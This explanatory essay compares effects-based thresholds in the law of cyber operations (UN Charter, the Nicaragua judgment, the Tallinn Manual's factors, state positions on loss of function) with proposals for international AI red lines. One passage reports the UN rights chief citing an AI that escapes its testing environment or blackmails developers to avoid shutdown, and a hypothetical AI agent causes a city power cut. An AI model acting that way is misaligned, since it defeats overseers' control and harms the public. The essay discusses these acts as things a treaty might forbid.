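# Effects-based thresholds from the law of cyber operations as a model for AI red lines

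## Two legal thresholds and the idea of an AI red line

An effects-based threshold is a legal line that an actor crosses by causing harm of a certain kind and size, whatever the tool. Since the late 1990s international lawyers have tried to draw such lines for cyber operations, which use computers or networks to achieve an aim in or through cyberspace, such as disabling or entering a foreign system. Their best-known attempt is the Tallinn Manual (first edition 2013, second 2017), a non-binding restatement by independent experts of how international law applies to cyber operations. People who want international limits on artificial intelligence call these limits "red lines", and they must likewise decide what would count as crossing one.

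The Charter of the United Nations, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, forbids force between states in one article and lets a state defend itself in another.

### A prohibition and a right to respond

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members "the threat or use of force" against one another. The Charter does not define force, but its drafters rejected a proposal to extend the ban beyond armed force, according to *Use of force* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Economic and political pressure therefore falls outside the article, even when it does a country more damage than a border skirmish would. The ban also applies only between states. A criminal gang that wrecks a foreign hospital's computers commits a crime, but Article 2(4) applies only if a state is responsible for the gang's actions.

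Article 51 preserves each state's "inherent right" to use force in self-defence, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to keep the peace. Otherwise, a state may lawfully use force abroad only with the Security Council's authorisation or the consent of the state on whose territory it acts.

Classifying an act as an "armed attack" has greater legal consequences than classifying it as a "use of force". A state that uses force without one of these justifications has broken international law. Its victim can demand reparation, sue if a court has jurisdiction, impose sanctions, or take countermeasures, which are steps short of force that would normally be unlawful. The victim cannot bomb the offender unless the use of force amounted to an armed attack. In that case, its response must be necessary and proportionate but need not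 be in kind. Finland and Israel both hold, in statements that CCDCOE collects, that a state may answer a grave enough cyber operation with kinetic (physical) weapons, such as bombs or missiles.

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all, and each must assist with whatever action "it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) also discusses Article 4, which has a lower threshold and provides for consultation whenever any member believes that its territory, independence or security is under threat. In 2007 hostile cyber operations targeted Estonia, which had joined NATO three years before. Michael Schmitt, a law professor who later directed the Tallinn Manual project, describes in the Lieber Institute's *The Evolution of Cyber Jus ad Bellum Thresholds*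 how government lawyers across the alliance had no ready answer to whether Article 5 applied ("jus ad bellum" is the law on when states may resort to force).

The threshold for a use of force is lower than the threshold for self-defence because too narrow a ban on force would let aggressors escape censure, while too wide a right of self-defence would let states turn small incidents into wars. Most states accept the awkward result that the victim of a lesser use of force may not respond with force. According to Schmitt, only the United States denies that there is a gap between the two thresholds.

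### What the judges decided in the Nicaragua case

The Charter leaves open how grave force must be before it becomes an armed attack. The ruling lawyers cite on this point is the June 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* by the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states.

Nicaragua had sued the United States two years earlier. The United States had armed, trained and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government, and people acting on its instructions had mined Nicaraguan harbours and attacked ports, oil installations and a naval base. The United States claimed collective self-defence, arguing that it was helping El Salvador resist rebels to whom Nicaragua was sending weapons. It withdrew after the judges accepted jurisdiction, and they ruled without it. Because an American reservation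 prevented the judges from applying multilateral treaties such as the Charter, they applied customary law, the rules that grow out of what states generally do and accept as binding. They found that the customary rules on the use of force were close to the Charter's.

Cyber lawyers often cite three paragraphs of the judgment. In paragraph 191, the judges separated the "most grave" forms of force, which amount to armed attacks, from less grave ones. Under paragraph 195, a state that sends irregular fighters across a border commits an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it an armed attack, rather than a mere frontier incident, had regular troops carried it out. The judges added that giving rebels weapons or supplies does not reach that level, though it may still be a use of force. In paragraph 228, they found that the United States had used force against Nicaragua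 by arming and training the contras, while funding them was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs but not a use of force.

The difference between the two thresholds decided much of the case. The United States breached the ban on force by arming foreign rebels. It pleaded self-defence, accusing Nicaragua of arming rebels too, but the plea failed because arming rebels did not amount to an armed attack.

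Cyber lawyers took from paragraph 195 the method of comparing an unfamiliar act with a familiar military one to see whether their scale and effects match. The judges had used "scale and effects" only to identify armed attacks, but the Tallinn experts also use the phrase for the lower threshold, the use of force. In a 1999 article, Schmitt relied on paragraph 228 to argue that if training guerrillas is a use of force, the ban on force can cover acts that do not themselves break anything or hurt anyone.

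Paragraph 228 fits a little awkwardly with a test of effects, though. The judges treated arming and training the contras as sufficient, without adding up the deaths the contras caused with American weapons, which is closer to a rule about conduct. France went further in its 2019 statement on cyber operations, counting training or financing people to carry out cyberattacks against France as a possible use of force, whereas the judges had held that money alone was not enough.

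### Instrument, target or effects

When American military lawyers began to study "computer network attack" in the late 1990s, they had no accepted standard for when it counted as a use of force. UN expert groups confirmed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that the UN Charter applies in cyberspace, but this does not settle which operations cross its thresholds. Lawyers first proposed three ways to classify these operations.

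The instrument approach classifies an operation by the means used, so troops, bombs and missiles count as force but an embargo does not. This is quick to apply, and states can predict the outcome before they act. It also fits the Charter's text, because Article 41 lists the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication" among measures that do not involve armed force. Read literally, that covers much of what cyber operations do. But the approach fails when a new method causes the same damage as a weapon. Blowing up a dam to flood a valley would be a use of force, while opening the dam by computer to cause the same flood would not. The International Court of Justice made that result hard to defend in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which held that the Charter's rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed".

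The target approach classifies a cyber operation by the system it strikes. In its strict form, it treats any intrusion into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or air-traffic control, as a use of force or even an armed attack, whether or not anything stops working. This lets a defender act sooner, because the defender usually learns which system an intruder has entered well before learning what the intruder means to do there. But spies also enter such systems, and in the first hours a defender may be unable to tell whether an intruder intends to spy or to cause damage. Espionage, however invasive, is not in itself a use of force under international law, as the Congressional Research Service notes in summarising Schmitt's criteria. Yet a state that followed the strict target approach could claim a right to go to war over reconnaissance.

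The effects approach classifies an operation by its results. Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the US State Department, publicly adopted it in 2012. He argued that cyber activities that proximately cause death, injury or significant destruction would likely count as a use of force, and gave as examples a nuclear plant meltdown, a flood from an opened dam, and aircraft crashes caused by interference with air-traffic control. The approach treats similar harms alike and does not become outdated when the tools change. But applying it involves uncertainty, because someone has to establish how much harm occurred and whether the operation caused it, often long after the event. Some serious harms also have no obvious military equivalent, such as a week in which nobody can use a bank account but nothing is physically destroyed.

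The governments that have taken a view generally favor the effects-based approach. France has written that the threshold depends on the effects of an operation and not on the digital means, and Germany has taken the same position. CCDCOE describes an emerging consensus on the core cases, which are operations that cause or are "reasonably likely" to cause physical damage, injury or death. Under that wording, an operation can cross the threshold before any damage occurs. The rival approaches still have some influence, because the Tallinn experts include the nature of the target and the military character of an operation among the factors they tell states to weigh.

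### Who wants AI red lines

An AI red line is a limit on the behaviour, use or development of AI that is meant to hold without exception. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) did much to popularise the phrase. Two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, launched the call at the UN General Assembly that September. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The signatories urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

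The organisers had a more modest plan for meeting the deadline. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing ministers would issue a joint statement launching them, with a treaty to follow. They gave examples of possible red lines, from nuclear command to self-replicating software, but endorsed none and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

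At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading AI companies had already made a related promise to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. But the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, objects that the companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that improves itself).

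Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, took up the demand on 7 September 2026, when he told the Human Rights Council that the countries that host AI development or belong to its supply chains should "come together around agreed red lines", with independent verification (Türk, 2026, *Volker Türk opening statement 07 September 2026*). A week later he wrote in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026).

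Governments have since taken steps towards an agreement but have not reached one. On 21 September, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where "frontier" means the most advanced. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Neither the United States nor China was among the 20 countries. The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

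In November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It contains no shared risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). A framework completed on that schedule would arrive about eleven months after the Global Call's deadline. On 24 November he was still asking the Security Council for "common baselines" for frontier systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails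 for AI*, 2026).

As of early December 2026, with less than a month to go, there is no general international agreement on AI red lines, but narrower limits exist. The European Union bans some uses of AI outright, and the American and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

### Four kinds of line

People who ask for red lines often want different things, which is part of the difficulty. The invented examples below all address the same danger, an AI system that attacks a power grid.

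| Kind of line | What crosses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence-based | A stated kind and amount of harm occurs, or is likely to occur | No AI system may cut off electricity to 100,000 people. |
| Conduct-based | A stated act takes place, whatever harm follows | No AI system may enter a grid operator's network without permission. |
| Capability-based | A model is able to do a stated dangerous thing, whether or not it does it | No developer may release a model that can shut down a power grid without human help. |
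| Technical | A system has a stated measurable feature | No developer may train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations. |

The same incident can cross some of the four lines and not others. A model that breaks into a grid operator's network, looks around and leaves has crossed the conduct-based line, but not the consequence-based one unless a blackout was likely. Whether its developer crossed the capability-based line depends on what the model could have done next, which may take weeks of testing to establish. The technical line depends only on how the developer trained the model, which the developer could have checked before the model ran.

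Real proposals mix these kinds of threshold. The Global Call's examples are mostly about conduct (handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system) or capability (building a system that can replicate itself without authorisation), and none sets an amount of harm or computation. The leaders who signed the September call wrote about capability thresholds. Türk told the Council that an AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, read this as a remark about capability thresholds, and the words "too powerful" support that reading. But escape and blackmail are acts, so it isn't clear whether Türk would forbid the acts, the models able to commit them, or both.

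Most of these lines correspond to an approach in the cyber debate. A technical line resembles the instrument approach, since both depend on the tool used. A conduct-based line against entering certain networks is a form of the target approach, and a consequence-based line is the effects approach. A capability line has no counterpart, because the law on the use of force does not cover what a state is merely able to do. The Nicaragua judges stated in paragraph 269 that no general rule limits a state's level of armaments, and that the only limits are those the state has itself accepted, by treaty or otherwise. States that wanted to restrict the possession of weapons have had to negotiate arms-control agreements.

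The parallel is limited because Articles 2(4) and 51 govern what states do to one another, whereas an AI red line would mostly have to bind companies, through the states that host them. The two articles also serve different purposes, and an AI red line would need to state its own. The threshold can be fairly low if crossing it only puts a developer in breach of a rule, but there is a case for a higher one if crossing it entitles a government to shut a system down by force. Most states set the threshold for armed attack above the one for use of force for the same reason.

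Cyber lawyers can offer long experience with a rule that does not mention the technology. Such a rule is attractive for AI, where a limit on computing operations may be out of date within a year or two. It is also risky, because the signatories of the Global Call want to prevent disasters, and a rule about harm may be breached only after the harm has occurred. Can states define a breach by the harm an AI system causes rather than by its technical features?

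## How the scale-and-effects test works

The scale-and-effects test is the best-developed attempt at a legal threshold that does not depend on the technology used. It comes from a list of factors that Michael Schmitt published in 1999 and the phrase "scale and effects" in the Nicaragua judgment.

### From the 1999 article to the Tallinn rules

Schmitt's article is based on the observation that states care about consequences, such as deaths and ruined cities, while the Charter bans an instrument, armed force. Schmitt took the ban as shorthand for harmful consequences, because consequences are hard to grade in a treaty and armed force usually does physical harm, while economic pressure seldom does. Computer attacks broke this link between instrument and harm, because their effects could range from temporarily shutting down an academic network to cutting power to a hospital with no back-up generator.

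Schmitt identified six features that usually distinguish the consequences of armed force from those of economic and political pressure: severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability and presumptive legitimacy. (The US National Academies count seven, as does Foltz in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, and Foltz's list includes responsibility.) If the foreseeable consequences of a computer attack resembled those of armed force on these points, the ban covered it. In one of his examples, which he classed as force, attackers disable an air-traffic control system in terrible weather and an airliner crashes. In another, they disrupt a university network to delay military research. He did not class this as force, because nothing breaks and any loss on a future battlefield depends on many other factors, such as whether the researchers can regenerate their data.

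He conceded that this method would produce more doubtful cases than a ban on an instrument, and he proposed treating those cases as uses of force by default. He thought this was safe because a doubtful operation would probably be an unlawful intervention anyway and would surely fall short of an armed attack, so calling it a use of force would not entitle anyone to go to war. The Tallinn experts later adopted his factors without this default.

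Under Rule 11 of Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), a cyber operation is a use of force "when its scale and effects are comparable to non-cyber operations" that amount to a use of force. The 2017 edition has the same sentence as Rule 69, as CCDCOE notes. The manual's twenty experts, legal scholars and practitioners whom CCDCOE brought together from 2009, meant "scale and effects" to cover both quantity and quality, or roughly how much happened and what kind of thing it was.

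According to Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, the experts applied the court's armed-attack phrase to the lower use-of-force threshold because every armed attack is also a use of force, so one method could serve for both. No state has objected. But the step is less secure than it looks, because the judges were comparing one kind of armed raid with another and only had to consider gravity. Someone who asks whether a cyber operation is a use of force must first decide whether it belongs with armed force at all, and measuring its gravity doesn't answer that question. The rule is also a little circular, because it defines a use of force by comparison with other uses of force.

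Rule 71 of the 2017 manual (Rule 13 in the first edition) applies the same scale-and-effects test to armed attack, where physical harm qualifies only if it is significant. In *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law*, Schmitt (2017) calls the standard legally accurate but "of little practical use" for operations that neither damage nor injure. In 1999 he thought an armed attack required physical damage or injury. He later told Lieber Institute readers that he had moderated that view and would now judge armed attacks by a similar weighing of factors, with a higher threshold.

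### From consequences to factors

A lawyer applying Rule 69 first describes the consequences: what broke or stopped working, who was hurt, over what area and for how long. Australia's government, which Schmitt and Pakkam quote, would also include harm that the attacker intended or could reasonably have expected.

The lawyer then looks for a kinetic operation with similar results. In a statement that CCDCOE reproduces, US Defense Department lawyers ask whether the injury or damage would count as force if it came from traditional means "like a missile or a mine". If the operation killed or injured people, or did more than trivial damage to property, the inquiry ends there, because the experts held that such acts are plainly uses of force.

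Some cases at the bottom of the range are just as easy to decide. In the experts' view, mere inconvenience or irritation never amounts to force, and neither does a psychological campaign that aims only to undermine confidence in a government or an economy. Drawing on the Nicaragua judgment, they also concluded that a state does not use force if it merely funds a hacking group in a foreign insurgency, but does if it gives an organised group malware and the training to attack another state with it.

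The experts could not agree on a bright line between these fixed points, so they offered an open-ended list of factors for lawyers to weigh. The commentary defines eight and mentions four others without defining them: the political climate, the attacker's identity and record, the nature of the target, and whether the operation suggests that military force will follow.

### The eight factors

Severity, immediacy, directness and measurability concern the effects of an operation.

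Severity is the amount and importance of the harm. It depends on the harm's scope, duration and intensity, and on how much the harm affects critical national interests. The more severe the harm, the more likely states are to treat the operation as a use of force. Severity is the only factor that can decide a case by itself.

Immediacy is how quickly the harm appears. Fast harm makes an operation more likely to count as a use of force because it leaves no time to settle the dispute or prevent the damage. The National Academies, summarising Schmitt's framework, put the fast end at seconds to minutes, as with a bomb, and the slow end at weeks or months, which is more typical of diplomatic or economic pressure.

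Directness is how closely a cause is linked to its effect. An explosion directly harms whatever is near it, while economic sanctions work through markets, and many other things influence the outcome. The case for classifying an operation as a use of force is stronger when the causal chain is shorter.

Measurability is how precisely anyone can state the harm, for example as the percentage of servers disabled or the amount of data corrupted. Precise figures make an operation more likely to be judged a use of force, because governments are readier to condemn harm they can see. Oddly, this means that if two operations are equally bad, the one whose harm is better documented is more likely to be judged a use of force. The experts also give the number of confidential files copied as an example, which is even stranger because copying files is espionage, and they agreed that espionage is not a use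 of force.

Invasiveness, military character, state involvement and presumptive legality concern the act, the actor, the target or the law.

Invasiveness is how far an operation intrudes on the target state and its systems. Breaking into a military system certified to the highest security standard is more invasive than exploiting a weakness in a small firm's open network. An operation also looks more invasive if it singles out one state, for instance by attacking addresses ending in "mil.ee", the Estonian military's domain. The experts urged caution with this factor because ordinary espionage would score high on it.

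Military character is the link between the operation and military activity. The case for classifying an operation as a use of force is stronger if soldiers carried it out or if armed forces were the target. The experts based this on the Charter's focus on military action.

State involvement ranges from operations by a state's own forces or intelligence agencies to those in which it plays a marginal part. Closer involvement weighs in favour of classifying an operation as a use of force. This factor involves some double counting, because Article 2(4) applies only when a state is responsible.

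Presumptive legality, by contrast, weighs against finding a use of force. International law permits what it does not forbid, and it has no general ban on propaganda, espionage or mere economic pressure, so an operation that resembles one of these is less likely to count as force. The commentary suggests asking whether states have generally treated this category of act as a use of force, but for a new kind of operation, that is the question in dispute.

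Half the factors in the scale-and-effects test do not concern effects, because Schmitt was looking for whatever sets armed force apart from other pressure. Some of those differences lie in the act itself, such as an army crossing a border, which an embargo usually does not do. The experts added military character and state involvement, which do not concern effects either.

### One power cut, two answers

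Suppose a foreign intelligence service enters a grid operator's control network and opens the circuit breakers that feed a city of 800,000 people. Engineers need 36 hours to restore power. No equipment is damaged, the hospitals run on generators, and investigators trace no death to the outage. (CCDCOE's teaching scenario *Cyber operation against the power grid* starts from similar facts.) Two careful lawyers, Adams and Brandt, accept these facts and have no stake in the outcome.

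Adams and Brandt disagree about the kinetic comparison. Adams compares the operation to an air raid with bombs that scatter conductive fibres over power lines, which short-circuit them without wrecking them. Brandt compares it to a neighbouring country that stops exporting electricity for 36 hours. Both comparisons match the operation's scale and effects, because the same city is dark for the same time. But the raid would be a use of force, while the export stop would be economic pressure. They differ in what the foreign state did, which a test of consequences was supposed to make irrelevant.

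With no agreed comparison, they turn to the factors.

| Factor | Adams: a use of force | Brandt: not a use of force |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A whole city lost a service on which water, heating and hospitals depend. | Nobody was hurt, nothing broke, and it was over in a day and a half. |
| Immediacy | The lights went out at once, and there was no time to negotiate. | The dangerous effects of a blackout build up over days, and power returned before they did. |
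| Directness | One set of commands opened the breakers. | Most losses depended on how well each household and business had prepared. |
| Measurability | The hours and the number of homes are known exactly. | Hours are easy to count, but fear and lost trade are not. |
| Invasiveness | The service broke into a protected network that controls vital equipment. | Spies break into the same networks, and that is not force. |
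| Military character | There is none, but a state can use force without using its army. | There is none: a civilian agency struck a civilian target. |
| State involvement | A state agency did it. | A state agency did it, which settles who is responsible and not what the act was. |
| Presumptive legality | Sabotage is not among the practices that international law tolerates. | A temporary interruption is closer to economic pressure than to violence. |

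Both lawyers have read the commentary correctly. Adams can cite the passage under which harm to critical national interests carries more weight. Brandt can cite the passage under which a highly invasive operation is unlikely to be a use of force if it causes only inconvenience, such as a temporary denial of service. They disagree mostly about severity, which Adams measures by the importance of what the city lost and Brandt by physical damage. Rule 69 doesn't establish which measure is right, though some governments have since taken a position on losses of function.

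The answer has limited legal consequences. Even if Adams is right, the victim may respond with force only if the power cut was also an armed attack. The operation may still be unlawful as an intervention or a violation of sovereignty if Brandt is right. Schmitt's 1999 default would have decided the case for Adams. Without it, each government relies on its own lawyers' view, and the Defense Department warns in its statement that the targeted state may see an operation differently.

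### Missing weights

The result in the power-cut case depends on how much each factor counts, and the experts gave no weights. Schmitt and Pakkam respond that the weights vary with the circumstances. They also acknowledge that governments choose among the factors and add their own, so there is "no consensus recipe".

Lawyers do manage with such lists in other areas of law. In *Prohibited Force*, a book on the meaning of "use of force", Erin Pobjie, an international lawyer at the University of Essex, describes one from Germany. German courts decide whether someone has committed *Nötigung* (unlawful coercion) by weighing factors such as the intensity of the force, the motive and the duration. A sit-in that blocks a road for one minute, for example, may be too brief to punish. The courts hear such cases all the time, and their rulings gradually show how much weight each factor carries. By contrast,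 Pobjie writes, the International Court of Justice has done little to clarify what counts as a use of force.

Could someone simply assign the weights? Pipyros, Thraskias and colleagues, in *A new strategy for improving cyber-attacks evaluation*, tried to turn the factors into a score for attacks on critical infrastructure. They tested two standard formulas. If each factor *i* has a score *x* and a weight *w*, and the weights add up to 1, simple additive weighting gives

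$$S = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

and the weighted product method gives

$$P = \prod_i x_i^{w_i}$$

They found weaknesses in the additive formula. The multiplicative formula made it hard to set a scale for classifying attacks, because its total does not rise in proportion to the scores. They therefore sorted the factors into groups, used different scales for different groups, and combined the two formulas.

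Two made-up cases show the difficulty. In the first, a military unit knocks a defence ministry's secure network offline for ten minutes, which scores 1 out of 10 for severity and 9 on each of the other seven factors. In the second, a state's contractor slowly sabotages a waterworks and fifty people die, which scores 10 for severity and 4 on each of the other factors. With equal weights, the additive formula gives the outage 8 and the sabotage 4.75. The sabotage would score higher only if severity carried more than about 36 per cent of the total weight, with the rest shared equally. The product formula has a different flaw, which is that a zero on any weighted factor, such as military character, makes the total zero however many people died.

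A lawyer would avoid the second mistake by following the experts and treating deaths as decisive before any weighing. In cases like the power cut, though, people using a formula would just argue about the weights instead of the verdict, and no state has agreed to any weights.

### Predictions about states

The experts wrote that the factors "are not formal legal criteria". They offered them as a guide to how other governments would probably classify an operation, reasoning that a state planning or suffering one needs to know this. Critics can fairly object that a government lawyer who asks whether an operation is lawful learns only how other states are likely to react, which depends partly on politics. Because the extra considerations include the attacker's identity and the political climate, the same blackout could count as force when an enemy causes it but not when an ally does. Pobjie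 finds "vague, ad hoc standards" unsatisfactory for a rule as basic as the ban on force.

The best reply is that, in international law, how states will classify an operation is hard to separate from how the law classifies it. States make the law, and only they can interpret it with authority. If enough of them classify operations in the same way over time, their view can become binding, so a good forecast of their reactions is also evidence of where the law is heading. The forecast may even have helped bring about the reactions it predicted. The Lieber Institute notes that a 2022 handbook of the US Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard lists all eight factors as elements that inform a state's decision.

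That depends on the forecasters knowing how the world's governments think. Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, one of the experts, warned in Gill's *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* (2014) against exaggerating the group's authority. Its members took part in a personal capacity, and the organisers did not try to balance it geographically. The legal experts on the first manual worked at institutions in North America, western Europe and Australia. Schmitt reports that for the second edition the Dutch foreign ministry arranged unofficial comments from more than fifty states and international organisations. This helps, although the rule and the factors did not change significantly.

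### Harms with no kinetic equivalent

An intruder who scrambles a country's land registry so that nobody can prove who owns a house causes a kind of harm that no bomb quite duplicates, even one that destroys the building where the records are kept. The factors are meant to help assess such cases. But Schmitt took his original six from the typical features of armed force, so a lawyer who uses them is still comparing the operation to a bombing, feature by feature. Harm that is slow, indirect and hard to count will score low on immediacy, directness and measurability even if it is severe.

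In 1999, Schmitt anticipated the objection that the test should consider severity alone. He answered that this would create a new standard, whereas he was interpreting an existing one. He argued that states had agreed to ban force and were more likely to accept a reading close to what they had agreed. Foltz similarly praises the framework for staying faithful to Article 2(4) while drawing on rival approaches. This defence is sound when interpreting the word "force" in a 1945 treaty, but it does not help anyone drafting a new treaty.

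### Pobjie's cluster of elements

Pobjie doubts that lawyers will ever find a checklist for the use of force, cyber or otherwise. She calls a legal term a "concept" if every one of its elements must be met. The war crime of wilful killing, for example, has five elements in the documents of the International Criminal Court, and a prosecutor must prove them all. She considers "use of force" a "type", which means that lawyers weigh its elements together, and a strong showing on some can make up for the absence of others.

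The elements are physical means, physical effects, the object or target, the gravity of the effects, and hostile intent. Pobjie tests each by looking for a recognised use of force that lacks it. An invasion that meets no resistance may have no physical effects. A single shot that soldiers fire across a border may be a use of force without being grave. Shells that land in a neighbouring country by accident can, at least in some circumstances, be a use of force without hostile intent. The only element Pobjie considers "probably" always necessary is some link between the target and another state.

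An operation can also score high without being classed as a use of force. In 1967 British aircraft spent several days dropping napalm on the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged tanker that had run aground on the high seas, to burn off its oil. The means and effects were plainly physical, and Britain had no police powers over the ship, yet the incident was not treated as a use of force under Article 2(4).

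Besides this basket, Pobjie sets requirements that must always be met because they come from the text of Article 2(4). At least two states must be involved, the act must belong to their international relations, and it must be directed against a state's territorial integrity or political independence or otherwise conflict with the UN's purposes.

Unlike the Tallinn factors, which are a forecast, Pobjie's elements are meant as law, and they are stricter about harm because only direct, physical effects count towards the total. That would remove much of Adams's case, such as the disruption to trade and daily life. The power cut would remain unsettled, because Pobjie considers it uncertain whether effects must be permanent and controversial whether cyber operations can make up for a lack of physical force. The hostile intent and the link to the victim state are clear enough, but a lawyer would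 have to weigh them against a physical effect that lasted 36 hours. Pobjie explains convincingly why the search for one decisive feature keeps failing, but leaves the weights to whoever applies the elements.

### What an AI rule would inherit

Suppose an AI red line copied the eight factors unchanged, and a company's AI agent, acting on no government's instructions, then caused the same 36-hour power cut. State involvement and military character would both be nil, so the incident would be further from the line than the foreign service's operation, even though residents lost power for just as long. Presumptive legality would also count in the developer's favour at first, because few laws yet forbid building or running such an agent.

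The drafters could strike out those three factors. The factors that concern effects would cause a subtler problem, because they give more weight to harm that is sudden, direct and easy to count. A model that crashes a grid does harm of that kind, but one that makes a hundred thousand frauds slightly more successful over two years does not, nor does one that gradually corrupts the records a health service relies on. If governments want to prevent such harms, a lack of immediacy, directness or measurability should not count against treating them as a breach. Investigators should instead consider those features as matters of proof.

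The lack of weights for the test's factors would cause more trouble in an AI rule than it does in the law on force. Governments can tolerate a vague ban on force partly because a doubtful case is usually unlawful on some other ground, but an AI developer whose system caused the power cut might face no other international rule. A developer also has to decide before release whether a system is likely to cross the line. If Adams and Brandt can disagree about an event that is over and fully documented, two safety teams will disagree about a forecast, and the developer's own team will have a reason to agree with Brandt. The *Statement on RSI 2026*, from civil-society groups, already complains that companies judge their own limits, and an unweighted list would let them continue to do so under a treaty.

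Two parts of the cyber method seem worth keeping. The first is the limit the experts put on the factors. Some harms always qualify, some never do, and the experts weigh the factors only for harms in between. An AI rule could make that middle range much narrower by putting figures on both ends, for example by always counting any death and never counting an outage of under an hour. The second is Schmitt's 1999 proposal to treat doubtful cases as breaches, which the experts left out. That default was defensible because a breach alone did not entitle the victim to use force. An AI rule could adopt it if the first consequence of a suspected breach were mild, such as a duty to suspend the system and admit inspectors. If the first consequence were a permanent ban or a forced shutdown, developers and their governments would fight every doubtful case, and the default would be much harder to defend.

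## Which kinds of harm count

Schmitt and Pakkam found no state that disputes the core cases of the scale-and-effects test, in which a cyber operation causes substantial harm to people or extensive damage to objects. Israel gives the example of a hacker who reprograms another country's railway controls so that trains are likely to collide.

States agree less about harm that leaves people and objects intact. Of NATO's 32 members, 27 have stated how international law applies to cyber operations, 17 individually and ten only through a joint EU declaration of November 2024. These figures come from ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a trade-press account of a CCDCOE paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu. Many allies would weigh severe non-physical harm, but Kasper and Veersalu warn that the positions vary in detail and that a government's silence on a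 point does not mean it agrees. Most of the statements that cover non-physical harm use hedged wording such as "may" and "cannot be ruled out".

### Loss of function

Loss of function means a system stops working without being physically damaged. The 36-hour power cut that Adams and Brandt disagreed about is an example.

Ireland said in 2023 that an operation that does no physical damage may still be a use of force, for instance if it significantly impairs the functioning of critical infrastructure. It argued that lawyers must read a treaty in light of its purpose, even if the drafters of 1945 never imagined a society that runs on computers. Norway (2021) considers effects "physical or otherwise". It treats digital sabotage of a power grid or telephone network as a possible use of force if the sabotage severely disrupts the functioning of the state, and as a possible armed attack if it severely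 damages or disables critical infrastructure.

Italy's 2021 position is harder to follow. Italy called it "controversial" to count mere loss of function as a use of force, then suggested that this could be justified because states can now interrupt essential services without breaking anything. But according to the Lieber Institute, when discussing armed attack, Italy listed "disruption in the functioning of critical infrastructure" beside death and destruction without hesitation. This is odd because armed attack is the higher threshold. Every armed attack is also a use of force, so the second passage seems to settle the question the first left open.

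Other governments count loss of function only if it lasts. Singapore said in 2021 that a cyber operation might be an armed attack "in certain limited circumstances" even without physical harm, and gave the example of a sustained, long-term outage of its critical infrastructure. The African Union, which has 55 member states, adopted a common position in January 2024. According to CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*, the Union holds that an operation that "permanently disables" critical infrastructure may be a use of force. There is some logic in this, because customers lose their supply from a permanently disabled power station just as they would if it had been bombed.

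The United States and Israel have tied their positions most closely to physical harm. In 2021 the United States told other governments to consider death, injury and damage to property, but did not mention loss of function. Israel said in 2020 that there "may be room to further examine" operations that cause no physical damage.

Adams could therefore cite Ireland and Norway to argue that the power cut was a use of force. Brandt could cite the American statement and add that 36 hours is far from permanent. Both would be quoting governments that say they apply an effects test.

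### Deleted and altered data

Governments seldom discuss data separately in their statements on the use of force. Norway mentions "crypto viruses", which scramble a victim's files, but its concern is the disruption that follows. Lawyers have argued about data mainly in the law of war, which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. That law defines an "attack" as an act of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or defence. This is a separate term from "armed attack" in Article 51. The definition matters because several of the main rules that protect civilians apply only to attacks.

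Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, sets out the competing definitions of an attack in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). On the narrowest view, no cyber operation is an attack, because none is violent in itself. No state publicly defends this view. All the Tallinn experts could accept a definition that covers operations reasonably expected to cause injury, death or physical damage. Most of them also counted operations that force the victim to replace physical parts, which they regarded as a form of damage. A minority thought disabling the system was enough. On the broadest view, corrupting or destroying data can be an attack even if every system keeps working. Scholars have argued for this view for years, and several states have adopted it more recently.

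All these views except the narrowest still have some support among states and experts. The question came up repeatedly at CyCon 2026, CCDCOE's annual conference in Tallinn, and Liivoja writes that no other question about the law of war in cyberspace has been as hard to settle.

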